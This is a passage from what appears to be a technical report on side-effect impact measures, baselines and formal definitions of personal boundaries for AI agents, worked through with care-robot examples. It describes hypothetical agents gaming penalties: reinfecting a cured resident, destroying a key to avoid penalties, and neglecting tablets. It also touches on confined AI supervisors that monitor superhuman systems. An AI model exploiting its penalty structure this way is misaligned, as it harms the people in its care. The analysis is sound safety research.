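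That is a pass in all three cases, but only if rewards are rare. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. If the car earned a point for every ten metres, its baseline would restart every ten metres, and at the red light the baseline would again be that of a moving car. Even rare rewards can come at the wrong time. The robot might return with both hands full, leave the front door open, and collect its reward when the bags reach the kitchen table. A rollout at the restart can penalize it for the vase that the wind is about to break. After that, the open door is part of the baseline, so the robot earns nothing by going back to close it and would have to close it before delivering the bags.

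Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review what they call the future inaction baseline, a world in which the agent does nothing from now on. For a single action, this is the same as the stepwise baseline with a rollout. The two differ when the agent chooses a plan for a longer period and compares the result with doing nothing over that period. The future inaction baseline then works like the initial inaction baseline within each period and resets at the start of the next.

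The result then depends on the length of the window. Suppose the red light is 30 seconds away. With a window of 60 seconds, the agent compares whole trips, and a trip that includes stopping leaves the pedestrian alive. With a window of 10 seconds, nothing bad happens before the first window closes, and by the time the car reaches the light, its baseline is a car already in motion. A longer rollout at the end of each window would detect the collision in advance, but it would also bring back the penalty that braking can't undo.

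Naiff and Goel think some offsetting within a short window is desirable, as with the door, and that even the undesirable kind may do little harm there. Reversing an old change is more dangerous because people may have made decisions based on it. If a resident sold their stairlift because the robot cured their bad knee, undoing the cure would leave them worse off than they were before it. This is a sensible reason to prefer short windows, but timing doesn't reliably separate the effects that were the point of the task from those that weren't. An agent can put a vase back on a belt as quickly as it can close a door, so a window long enough to allow one also allows the other.

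Naiff and Goel also describe a penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that depends on how much the deviation has changed since the previous step:

γ · d(next state; baseline) − d(current state; baseline)

The robot loses points when it opens the door, because the deviation goes up, and gets points back when it closes the door, because the deviation goes down. If the agent discounts later penalties by the same γ, all the intermediate terms cancel when the penalties are added up. If the deviation starts at zero, the total is the deviation of the final state, multiplied by γ once for each step taken. The robot therefore has a reason to close the door, which the stepwise baseline did not give it. But with the initial inaction baseline, an agent that puts the vase back on the belt gets its points back in the same way.

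Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. The repairs support this conclusion, since each one gets some cases right by relying on information from outside the baseline, such as a reward that tracks the finished task, the timing of rewards, or a causal graph.

### Giving up options to avoid a penalty

The stepwise baseline has another defect when the deviation measure is attainable utility, which depends on how well the agent could pursue various other goals. The agent becomes dynamically inconsistent and is willing to accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later. Outside special cases such as bargaining, an agent with a stable goal shouldn't want this, since it could ignore the options it doesn't need.

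Suppose a care robot has to fetch a parcel from the other side of the house. It starts ten squares from a locked medicine cabinet, passes within one square of it, and ends up ten squares away on the far side. The robot has a key but no plan to open the cabinet. One of the goals in the designer's deviation measure happens to be "reach the medicine", which has a value of 0.9ⁿ when the medicine is n squares away.

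That value is about 0.35 at the start, 0.90 at the closest point and 0.35 again at the end. At each step, the robot loses points for the difference between moving and standing still. Without discounting, these penalties add up to 0.55 on the way towards the cabinet and 0.55 on the way past it, or 1.10 in total.

Suppose the robot destroys its key before it sets off. The value of the medicine goal falls from 0.35 to 0, so the robot is penalised 0.35 points once. The value then stays at 0 wherever the robot stands, so the walk adds no further penalty. The robot has saved 0.75 points by giving up an option it never meant to use, but the resident, who may one day need it to fetch the medicine, is worse off.

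The other two baselines have the same problem. Under both, the comparison robot stays ten squares from the cabinet, so the real robot loses points whenever it gets closer. It would gain by slowing itself down until it could reach the medicine no faster than a robot that had never moved. This happens because the deviation measure depends on what the agent could do as well as on the state of the house. Counting intact vases would avoid this, because destroying a key doesn't change the number of vases, but somebody would have to decide that vases are what matters.

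### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a reasonable comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent drives a car along a winding road. If the agent stopped acting at any point, the car would miss the next bend and crash. The agent can therefore spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the car would be wrecked in the baseline anyway.

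Comparing with an earlier moment doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so the car would crash even in the initial inaction baseline. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that is harmful to interrupt. A care robot lifting the resident out of the bath has this problem if doing nothing is defined as having its motors off.

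The obvious remedy is a better default, such as following the road, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest. They add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They think researchers must solve this problem before anyone can use impact measures for tasks that need continuous control.

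The remedy also changes the purpose of a baseline. An inaction baseline is supposed to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's without requiring anyone to define a good outcome. A default such as "follow the road" describes how a competent driver behaves. A designer who writes such a default for every situation has begun to specify what ought to happen, and impact measures were meant to avoid most of that work.

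Even with a safe default as the baseline, the comparison can be too precise. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances grow, almost any action leads to a future very different from the one without it. A robot that crosses a room may alter next month's weather. If the impact measure counts such differences, the robot either does nothing or, with a lower β, faces a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. The robot's walk hardly changes the probability of rain, so its penalty would be small. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021. The method would also miss the damage done by a robot that prevented some of the visitors' accidents but broke vases equally often itself, because the probability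 of a broken vase would stay the same.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

None of the recent baselines below resolves the trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the stepwise baseline, partly because the initial one can penalize or reward a single action repeatedly. Its experiments are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. An agent on a small grid earns a reward for reaching a goal and can smash the vats in its way. In some layouts, one of the vats holds a trapped person.

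In one layout, an agent with no penalty smashed the occupied vat to take a shortcut, which freed the person inside in 98.7% of the last 100 training games. With the stepwise penalty added, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. If the agent does nothing, the vat stays whole and the person stays trapped, so the baseline, as designed, penalizes the damage but gives the agent no reason to rescue the person. The researchers then added a term that rewards actions that improve the other person's prospects compared with doing nothing, and the rate rose to 99.8%. These experiments don't test the trade-off, though, because a smashed vat stays smashed and the agent never has the chance to undo a harm it has set in motion.

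Nayebi uses a stepwise comparison for a different purpose. In the multi-round version of that design, no move may raise the expected loss of human control above what it would be if the agent did nothing that round. This limits each new loss but doesn't require the agent to restore control that people lost through an earlier move. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the designer specify a cautious baseline action for each state, which may be doing nothing or the action with the least known harm.

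Marklund and colleagues' baseline is a world without the agent, defined separately from any action the agent could take, and it allows for people continuing to improve that world. This avoids the problem of the motionless robot. But the baseline is used to judge performance, not to penalize the agent at each step, so it doesn't settle how to get an agent to close the door without undoing the cure.

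*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalizing specific bad actions that a machine can check, such as running a destructive command, which requires no baseline world. It warns against penalizing a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. Its rule is never to penalize the agent for failing to do something. That is sound advice for keeping an agent from doing nothing, but at the red light the harm comes from failing to brake. Such a penalty would protect the pedestrian only if driving through a red light were on the list of bad actions.

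## Does the definition of a boundary violation already contain a baseline?

Two of the most precise definitions of a boundary violation need a baseline, even though a rule against violating boundaries mentions neither a starting state nor a robot that stands still. Under Critch's formula for infiltration, the same treatment of a person can score high or zero depending on which possible histories of the world the designer includes. A definition by David Dalrymple (davidad) compares an action with an alternative action, and a person's behaviour with a model of how people typically behave.

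### The formula for infiltration

In Part 3a of the «Boundaries» series, Critch defines infiltration as

Infil(φ) = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here V, A, P and E are the system's inside, actions, perceptions and environment at moment t. The reference distribution φ gives a probability to every possible history of the world. I is the conditional mutual information at one moment, and Agg combines its values across all moments into a single number. Critch leaves open whether Agg is a plain average, an average in which later moments count less, or the maximum.

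To see what I measures, imagine trying to predict whether the resident of the care robot's home is about to eat. You already know everything about the resident's body and thoughts, what they are doing and what they perceive. Now somebody tells you the state of everything else in the world. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which this reduces your uncertainty:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

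H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X for someone who knows Z, and H(X | Y, Z) is what remains once they know Y as well. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

Infiltration is zero if knowing the environment never improves the prediction. The environment can still have a large effect on the resident if that effect passes through the senses. When the smell of dinner makes the resident hungry, the smell is already among their perceptions, so knowing what is in the oven doesn't improve the prediction. In practice, nobody's infiltration is exactly zero, because germs get into everyone.

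### A device that forces the resident to eat

Suppose that every day at noon the resident is not hungry and, left alone, would refuse any food. A hidden device can take over the muscles of their arms and jaw and make them eat. Each day it is randomly set to on or off, independently of other days, and the resident can't perceive which. Everything else is the same every noon. The example and the calculation are original to this report and do not come from Critch.

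Someone who knows only the resident's inside, actions and perceptions can't tell whether the resident is about to eat, but could predict it perfectly by also knowing the state of the device. Infiltration at noon therefore equals the uncertainty about the device. If the device is on one day in a hundred, that uncertainty is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

| Probability that the device is on | Infiltration at noon, in bits |
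|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/100 | 0.08 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 99/100 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 |

When the device is always on, it controls all of these meals, yet the formula gives the same result as if nobody had ever built the device. This is because mutual information measures how much one thing varies with another, and a device that is always on doesn't vary. If a robot's designer calculated infiltration from the home's own history, a robot that was force-feeding the resident on half of all days could reduce its penalty to zero by doing it every day.

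Total control can be detected only if the reference distribution includes noons without the device. Those noons serve as a baseline, though one made up of a range of cases rather than the single course of events that impact measures use. In both methods, a designer has to specify what else could have happened.

The result also depends on what the resident can perceive. If the device has a warning light that the resident can see, the device's state becomes part of the resident's perceptions. Infiltration then drops to zero even if the device is on half the time, because the formula can't distinguish a forced meal from a response to the light.

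Memory has a similar effect. Suppose the device is permanently on in half of all homes and absent from the rest. On the first day, infiltration at noon is 1 bit. From the second day on, the resident remembers being forced to eat, so their inside already reveals whether there is a device, and infiltration is zero. The total is 1 bit if Agg is the maximum, but less than 0.003 bits if Agg is the average over a year of noons, although the device has forced 365 meals on everyone who has one.

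### Crossings that the resident decides on

Infiltration doesn't distinguish a violation from a welcome crossing either. Critch draws this distinction with what the series calls a decision rule, a function that takes a system's inside, actions and perceptions, but not its environment, and returns probabilities for its inside and actions a moment later. What happens next also depends on the environment to some extent, so every such rule has a description error, which is zero only if the rule predicts the system perfectly. In that case infiltration is zero as well. The error doesn't measure how wisely the system decides, so a rule that accurately predicts bad choices has a low error.

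Critch counts no violation when the two paramecia exchange DNA, because each one's decision rule keeps running and leads it to open up. The DNA still gets inside without passing through the receiver's perceptions, so it would presumably count as infiltration. The formula measures crossings, and a designer also needs the decision rule to tell which of them are violations.

*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) discusses a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut them open to remove a tumour. Dalrymple points out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. The patient needs some recognised way of opening their own boundary, which Dalrymple calls a boundary protocol. Dalrymple thinks a full theory of such protocols would be better than the current mathematics of boundaries, but doesn't see how to fill in the details. So although the role of consent is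 clear enough in words, the formula still barely distinguishes surgery from a stabbing.

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asks how a virus entering a cell differs from a nutrient entering it, if we aren't allowed to mention the cell's preferences. Viruses generally don't tear the cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. A possible answer in Critch's terms is that the virus goes on to destroy the cell's decision rule, whereas nutrients keep it working. But this answer also relies on a baseline, because it compares what happens to the rule after the crossing with what would have happened to it otherwise.

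Whether a forced meal breaks the resident's decision rule also depends on when the AI learned the rule. Suppose the AI learns it by watching the resident for a year, with the feeding device on throughout. The rule "eats at noon, hungry or not" fits perfectly, and every forced meal follows it. If the AI had watched the year before, it would have learned that the resident refuses food when they aren't hungry, and the first forced meal would have broken the rule. Consent therefore solves the problem only if the designer has already decided which period shows the resident making their own decisions, and that depends on what counts as the resident's undisturbed state.

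### Which histories belong in the reference distribution?

Dalcy, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that the choice of φ is subjective. Dalcy's example comes from Lenia, a family of simulated worlds in which smooth patterns move, collide and sometimes fall apart. A pattern called a glider keeps its shape as it travels. Intuitively it has a boundary, because it would also keep its shape through various disturbances, such as bullets fired at it.

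Suppose φ contains only histories in which one glider crosses an otherwise empty world. Infiltration into the glider is low, but it is probably also low for many arbitrary pieces of that world, because so little happens there. Dalcy calls this "accidental boundary-ness". Adding histories with bullets and other patterns removes the accidental boundaries, but somebody then has to decide which disturbances to include and how often they occur. The formula doesn't exclude histories that begin so precisely arranged that everything decays into noise, though it would seem unnatural to give them much weight.

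Dalcy accepts that there may be one true distribution for our physical world, on which all observers could agree. Such a distribution would settle the argument about gliders, but it would help the resident only if it gave enough weight to homes without the device.

Dalcy's remedy is to start with the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a limited supply of food. The reference distribution should contain the histories that these mechanisms can produce. If nobody can agree on a distribution, Dalcy would start from a causal model of the mechanisms and look for boundaries by intervention, which means changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

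This works well for the feeding device. An experimenter switches it on and the resident eats, then switches it off and the resident refuses. The result is the same whether the device normally runs every day or once a year. In terms of Critch's formula, the experimenter has replaced the home's history with one in which a coin toss controls the device, so infiltration at noon is always 1 bit. The intervention still depends on a reference case, though, because the experimenter had to think of switching the device off.

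### Finding agents by experiment

Dalcy has in mind the methods in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it tries to go left, only 30% of the time. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time. After enough rounds to learn this, the mouse starts going left. This change in behaviour is evidence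 that going left or right is a decision and that the mouse is after the cheese.

The algorithm does this systematically for every pair of variables. It holds everything else fixed, changes one variable, and draws an arrow if the other responds. The variables include the mechanisms themselves, such as how slippery the ice is and which rule the mouse follows. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. They provide proofs and worked examples, but no trials on animals or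 people.

The same test suggests a better way to detect the feeding device, though nobody seems to have tried it. A resident who learns that the soup has gone off normally stops eating it. With the device on, they finish the bowl whatever they know about it. By this test, eating is no longer the resident's decision, and the result doesn't depend on how often the device is on. But a resident's digestion doesn't respond to such news either, and nobody would call that a violation. To conclude that the device has taken something away, we again have to know something about the case without it, namely that eating would have been the resident's decision.

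The results also depend on how the experimenter describes the world. If a model includes the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the algorithm classifies the position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame, and add that a coarser or finer description may affect whether the method finds any agents.

One of their failures is especially awkward for a care robot. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. They treat this as an error and hope to correct it. Until they do, a robot that fully adopted the resident's goals could be classified as part of the resident, leaving no boundary between them for the robot to respect.

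### Dalrymple's two comparisons

In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple defines what it means to pierce a boundary. The boundary belongs to a simplified causal model of the world, in which the environment affects a person only through their perceptions. An action pierces the boundary if it causes this model's predictions to become worse than they would otherwise have been, relative to the best model that divides the world in the same way but allows influences across the boundary. In symbols, let

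excess(action) = error of the boundary model − error of the best model that allows crossings

An action then pierces the boundary if

excess(action) > excess(alternative action)

The subtraction in the first line excludes errors unrelated to the boundary. If the resident tosses a coin to choose between soup and salad, neither model can predict lunch, so the coin adds nothing to the excess. The second line limits the robot's responsibility to what its own action changes.

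Suppose the boundary model describes typical people and gives a 1% chance that someone who isn't hungry will eat. If the robot switches on the feeding device and the resident eats, the model's error is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A model that includes the device predicts the meal with certainty and has no error, so the excess is about 6.6 bits. If the robot leaves the device off, the resident refuses the meal as predicted, and the excess is only about 0.01 bits. Under this definition, switching the device on therefore pierces the boundary each time, even if the robot does it every day.

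This is a clear improvement on calculating infiltration from the home's own history, but it works only because the model describes typical people. If the designer refits the boundary model to a year in which the device was always on, the model predicts that the resident will eat, and the excess disappears. If one measures errors in bits and always uses the best-fitting boundary model, the average excess is exactly the conditional mutual information in Critch's formula. With the refitted model, even freeing the resident can count as piercing the boundary. If the model gives a 99% chance that the resident will eat, switching the device off and letting the resident refuse raises the excess by about 6.6 bits.

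The other comparison, between two actions, also needs a reference. Dalrymple concludes that withholding a cure doesn't pierce a boundary because failing to do something beneficial is not a counterfactual impact. This holds if the alternative is to do nothing, because withholding the cure is doing nothing. If the alternative were to hand over the cure, withholding it could well increase the error, and one respondent asks about this case, in which the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent that. Dalrymple's conclusion therefore depends on an inaction baseline. The definition doesn't specify whether inaction means skipping the latest action or never having acted.

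| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speech that distracts someone | Probably not | It reaches them through the senses in the usual way |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | An omission is not a counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can typically walk to nearby streets |
| Giving away food that the person would have bought | Probably not | They have the typical amount of control over accepting it |
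| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advert | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the influence is of a typical kind |

The verdict on concrete changes if the person inside is already effectively a prisoner. More concrete then adds no further error and so doesn't pierce the boundary. The inaction baselines similarly let an agent spill coffee without a penalty in a car that would otherwise have crashed.

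Speech is the easier of the two cases about communication. Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. Either one pierces the boundary if it takes a route that the boundary model leaves out, instead of the usual route through the senses. A sound does this if it causes physical damage, or if it is so far outside the normal range that the model of perception no longer applies.

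Advertising is a harder case, and Dalrymple calls it a weak point of the whole concept. An unprecedented stimulus that overwhelms people's judgement would count as piercing. But ordinary advertising is already part of typical life, so the boundary model predicts its effects, and an AI can use the same methods without piercing anything. The definition therefore permits any manipulation that was common when the designer built the model. The starting-state baseline has the same problem, since it also takes the world at one moment as the standard.

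Dalrymple would add separate protections against psychological harm. One is to ban autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Confined AI supervisors of roughly human ability would enforce the ban by rejecting any planned action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The ban would rule out most care robots if they counted as superhuman. Another protection is a test for deception, which requires a model of what people believe.

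Even after people agree on a model and an alternative, someone still has to decide how much extra error is too much. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks how much of a toxin one person may give another before it violates a boundary, and gives as examples the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol. The commenter doubts that a single rule covers all of these, and expects that people will have to choose some boundaries, such as those of property and towns, by preference.

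### Can an algorithm find the boundary in the data?

Nobody would have to make these choices if the data determined where the boundary is and how the person behaves within it. Most attempts to infer this from data use Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between an inside and an outside such that, once you know the blanket, knowing the inside doesn't help you predict the outside, or vice versa. Critch's boundary is an approximate version that also distinguishes perceptions from actions.

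*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a blanket can't follow an agent that moves. Suppose a model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. The resident will go to the front door if the bell rings and otherwise stay in their chair. A blanket is a fixed set of regions, so one that surrounds both the chair and the hall also contains some empty air, and one that surrounds only the chair or only the hall may miss the resident. A model could instead have a variable for "the resident", wherever they are, but whoever built that model has already identified the resident and doesn't need a blanket to do so.

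John Wentworth replied that a blanket can consist of quantities that aren't tied to fixed regions, such as the temperature at the surface of the resident's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and withdrew the general claim, but pointed out that such quantities don't automatically fit into a causal diagram. Without causal arrows, it is hard to tell which parts of the boundary are perceptions and which are actions. So the objection counts against the simplest way of constructing Markov blankets for moving agents, but doesn't rule such blankets out.

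*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that allows the blanket to move. It labels each observed element, such as a particle, as inside, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, but an element can't go from the inside to the environment without first being part of the boundary. At the same time, the algorithm learns a simple model of how the three groups influence each other, with no direct influence between the inside and the environment. On data from a simulated burning fuse, the labels follow the flame as it travels, even though the material that makes up the flame keeps changing.

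This allows a boundary to move but doesn't settle which boundary to choose. Beck and Ramstead point out that every element has a Markov blanket at every moment, so having one doesn't make something an object. They choose among the blankets by parsimony, preferring labels that lead to a compact description of the whole system, and don't claim that these labels have any deeper significance.

Their test on Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls, shows that parsimony doesn't always determine a single boundary. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment. In its second most common solution, it labelled the stationary balls as the boundary, a moving ball on one side as the object, and a moving ball on the other side as the environment. Both descriptions are sensible. For a person, the difference would be serious,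 because one solution could place something inside the boundary that the other leaves unprotected.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, makes the general point that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. The algorithm is also hard to combine in practice with Dalrymple's definition, which needs a model that predicts well. Beck and Ramstead warn that the current version is unreliable for prediction, partly because it treats everything nonlinear as noise.

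Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that one can identify a blanket only after deciding what is inside it. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If we choose the brain's command as the inside, its blanket has to include the spinal neurons, which the command affects, and anything else that directly affects those neurons. The doctor's hammer therefore becomes part of the patient's boundary. The blanket also depends on the model's level of detail, because a more detailed model would put muscles and tendons between the hammer and the neurons.

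A chemistry simulation confirms that the choice of boundary variables can decide the result. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, studied spots of a chemical that grow, divide, compete for another chemical and die. The paper tested whether the state of a spot's edge accounts for the statistical connection between its core and its surroundings. Across about 96,000 observations of spots, the mutual information between core and surroundings was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Controlling for the chemical concentrations at the edge reduced it by 19%, to 0.061, while controlling for the flow of chemicals across the edge increased it by 73%, to 0.130.

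The increase occurs because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Once you know the flow, a higher concentration inside implies a higher one outside, so the inside becomes more informative about the outside. Pearson compared core and surroundings at the same moment, whereas infiltration relates one moment to the next, so the numbers don't measure infiltration. But Critch's formula uses the same kind of quantity, and two reasonable descriptions of an edge moved that quantity in opposite directions.

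If an algorithm chooses the boundary, someone must still choose the data it learns from. Beck and Ramstead describe their definition of an object's type as specific to its environment, because the blanket reflects the behavior of both the object and its surroundings. If the algorithm learned only from a home in which the feeding device ran at every meal, it might well label the device as part of the resident, because the two always move together. The device's grip on the resident's jaw would then count as the resident's own action, and a robot that removed the device would be crossing the resident's boundary.

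## Does a rule against violating boundaries give a reason to undo good effects?

A rule against violating boundaries can give a reason to undo good effects, depending on what the rule counts. A designer could turn "respect the resident's boundary" into at least three rules for the care robot, and one of them rewards the robot for making the resident ill again.

An act ban rules out any action that would violate the resident's boundary. A running total allows every action but deducts points for each violation the robot commits, and it keeps the count for the robot's whole working life. A condition penalty deducts points for each day the resident's condition differs from an undisturbed one. Nobody seems to have tested boundary rules for offsetting, so the care robot cases below, including their numbers, are original.

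### The cure

The resident has an infection that would last another 30 days. They ask the robot for medicine, take it and recover the same day, and the robot earns 20 points. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for each violation under the running total. Under the condition penalty, suppose it loses 1 point for each day the resident's condition differs from the undisturbed condition, meaning the one they would be in if the robot had never acted.

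| Points for the robot | Act ban | Running total | Condition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat the infection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure the resident and leave it at that | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Cure the resident, then reinfect them after a day | Not allowed | 10 | 19 |

Under the condition penalty, the healthy resident differs from the baseline for 30 days, so a robot that leaves the cure in place scores 20 − 30 = −10 points. A robot that reinfects the resident after a day loses 1 point and scores 19. As in the Vase world, changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because at p points a day, reinfecting the resident always scores 29p points more than leaving the cure in place.

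The robot has no incentive to reinfect the resident under either the act ban or the running total. The resident agreed to the medicine, so giving it crossed their boundary without violating it and doesn't count against the robot. Reinfecting them would be a violation because it puts germs into their body without their agreement.

This doesn't depend on the numbers, because a running total can only rise or stay the same. Once the robot has its reward, undoing the cure earns nothing more and can't lower the total, so the robot does no better than if it had left the cure alone. The same argument covers a rescued vase or a cooked dinner.

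But a rule that gives no reason to undo a cure may give no reason to maintain it either. Suppose the resident needs a tablet every day and relapses without it. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple's view was that withholding a cure violates no boundary. So if carrying tablets takes any effort, the robot can collect its 20 points and then stop bringing the tablets without breaking either rule.

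Combining the two approaches, with an impact measure for the furniture and a ban on certain acts toward people, can still give the robot a reason to undo good effects. If the impact measure counts the resident's recovery as a deviation, the robot nets 19 points by withholding the tablets after the first day. The ban stops the robot from reinfecting the resident but not from neglecting them, so the designer also has to take the resident's health out of the impact measure.

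### The rolling cart

The act ban has the opposite weakness. Suppose the robot pushes a laundry cart down a ramp, believing the hall is empty, and then the resident steps out at the bottom. The robot has three seconds to catch the cart.

Whether or not the push was wrong, it is over, and the remaining question is whether the robot may now stand still. Under Dalrymple's definition, an action pierces a boundary if it does worse than some alternative. If that alternative is doing nothing, standing still can't do worse, because standing still is doing nothing. The ban therefore doesn't require the robot to catch the cart. The agent that drove through the red light did so because of the same gap.

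Whether a running total gives the robot a reason to catch the cart depends on when a violation is counted. If the designer counts the expected collision at the moment of the push, the robot loses 10 points then and gains nothing by catching the cart. If the designer counts a collision only when the cart hits someone, and then traces it back to the push, the robot saves 10 points by catching the cart. This second version is a history-wide rule, because the robot is responsible for everything it has set in motion.

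Logicians call a duty like this one a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when an agent has already failed in another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a medicine cabinet that an agent ought to keep full. If the cabinet isn't full, the agent ought to place an order next. The researchers also checked such an obligation by computer, using an agent on a small grid that had a duty to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. They forced the agent to move towards a playground instead, and verified that it then had a duty to return to the start, with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it could try again.

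Ordinary penalties may not produce duties like this. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) presents a method that penalizes a learning agent for violating norms, and it lists contrary-to-duty obligations among the things the method may fail to capture.

A designer could keep the act ban and add a duty to stop any threat to the resident's boundary that the robot's own actions have created. This duty covers the cart but gives the robot no reason to undo the cure. To apply it, the robot has to know which threats wouldn't exist if it had never acted. The rule therefore needs the initial inaction baseline again, but only to identify the threats the robot created, so the resident's health no longer counts as a deviation.

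### One violation to prevent five

Another defect of the history-wide running total is that it can favor committing a new violation to prevent several others. Suppose the cart is heavy and heading for five visitors, and the robot can stop it only by shoving the resident into its path. The penalty is 10 points for the one new violation and 50 for the five collisions, so the robot shoves the resident.

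Philosophers have discussed this case with killings instead of carts. On a familiar view, you may not kill one person to prevent somebody else from killing five, because the constraint applies to what you do and isn't a goal of having fewer killings in the world. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this reply gives no guidance if the five killings would also be yours. Johnson rejects the idea that people may violate a constraint to reduce their own total number of violations, and argues that constraints must be relative to the time of acting as well as to the person. Frances Kamm's 2013 lecture *Who Turned the Trolley?* discusses whether someone who would otherwise kill many people may kill fewer instead, even if someone who would otherwise only let many people die may not.

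For a robot, the cautious answer seems better. A robot that may shove people whenever it calculates that the result would be better is dangerous when it miscalculates. With the act ban and the added duty, the robot must try to stop the cart, but only by means that the ban allows.

A rule that counts only collisions also permits the robot to risk them. Suppose that pushing the cart and running after it saves the robot time worth 1 point, and that the robot fails to catch the cart once in a hundred times. The expected penalty is 0.1 points, so the robot does this regularly.

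Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* gives a reason to judge the push itself. They argue that recklessness depends on the evidence an agent can reasonably be expected to have, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if an all-knowing expert could have predicted a miss. By the same standard, the robot that believed the hall was empty may have done nothing wrong in pushing the cart, but the robot that pushes it towards people every day has done wrong, however good it is at catching the cart. A designer therefore needs the ban to cover risky actions and the duty to cover the mistakes that remain.

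### Medicine, teaching and persuasion

Holding an agent responsible for its whole history works better for boundaries than for impact measures. Nearly every useful task leaves a lasting difference in the world, all of which an initial inaction baseline counts, but few tasks require violating a boundary. The robot can cook, tidy and fetch parcels for years without adding to its count of violations, and it still has a reason to catch the cart. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* called for a baseline that would prevent undesirable offsetting and allow the desirable kind. For effects on people, a boundary rule that covers the agent's whole history comes close to this. It doesn't give the robot a reason to close the front door to protect a vase, unless the vase falls within somebody's boundary.

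The exceptions are tasks that do good through something the rule counts as a violation. Suppose the resident has collapsed and can't consent to treatment. Under an act ban without exceptions, the robot lets them die. Under the running total, the robot loses 10 points once for treating the resident, so it treats them if the rescue gains more points than that, and it has no reason to reverse the treatment later.

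If the rule counts a violation for as long as the violation lasts, it can give the robot a reason to undo a good effect. Suppose the treatment leaves a small pump under the resident's skin, and each day with the pump adds another penalty point. The robot then has a reason to remove the pump, whether or not the resident still needs it. That is the right incentive if the resident wakes up and objects to the pump. If they wake up and want to keep it, the count should stop. But before they wake up, the rule gives the robot a reason to remove something that may be keeping them alive. Even a pump the resident asked for could cause this problem if the designer measured violations by infiltration alone, since that formula doesn't include consent.

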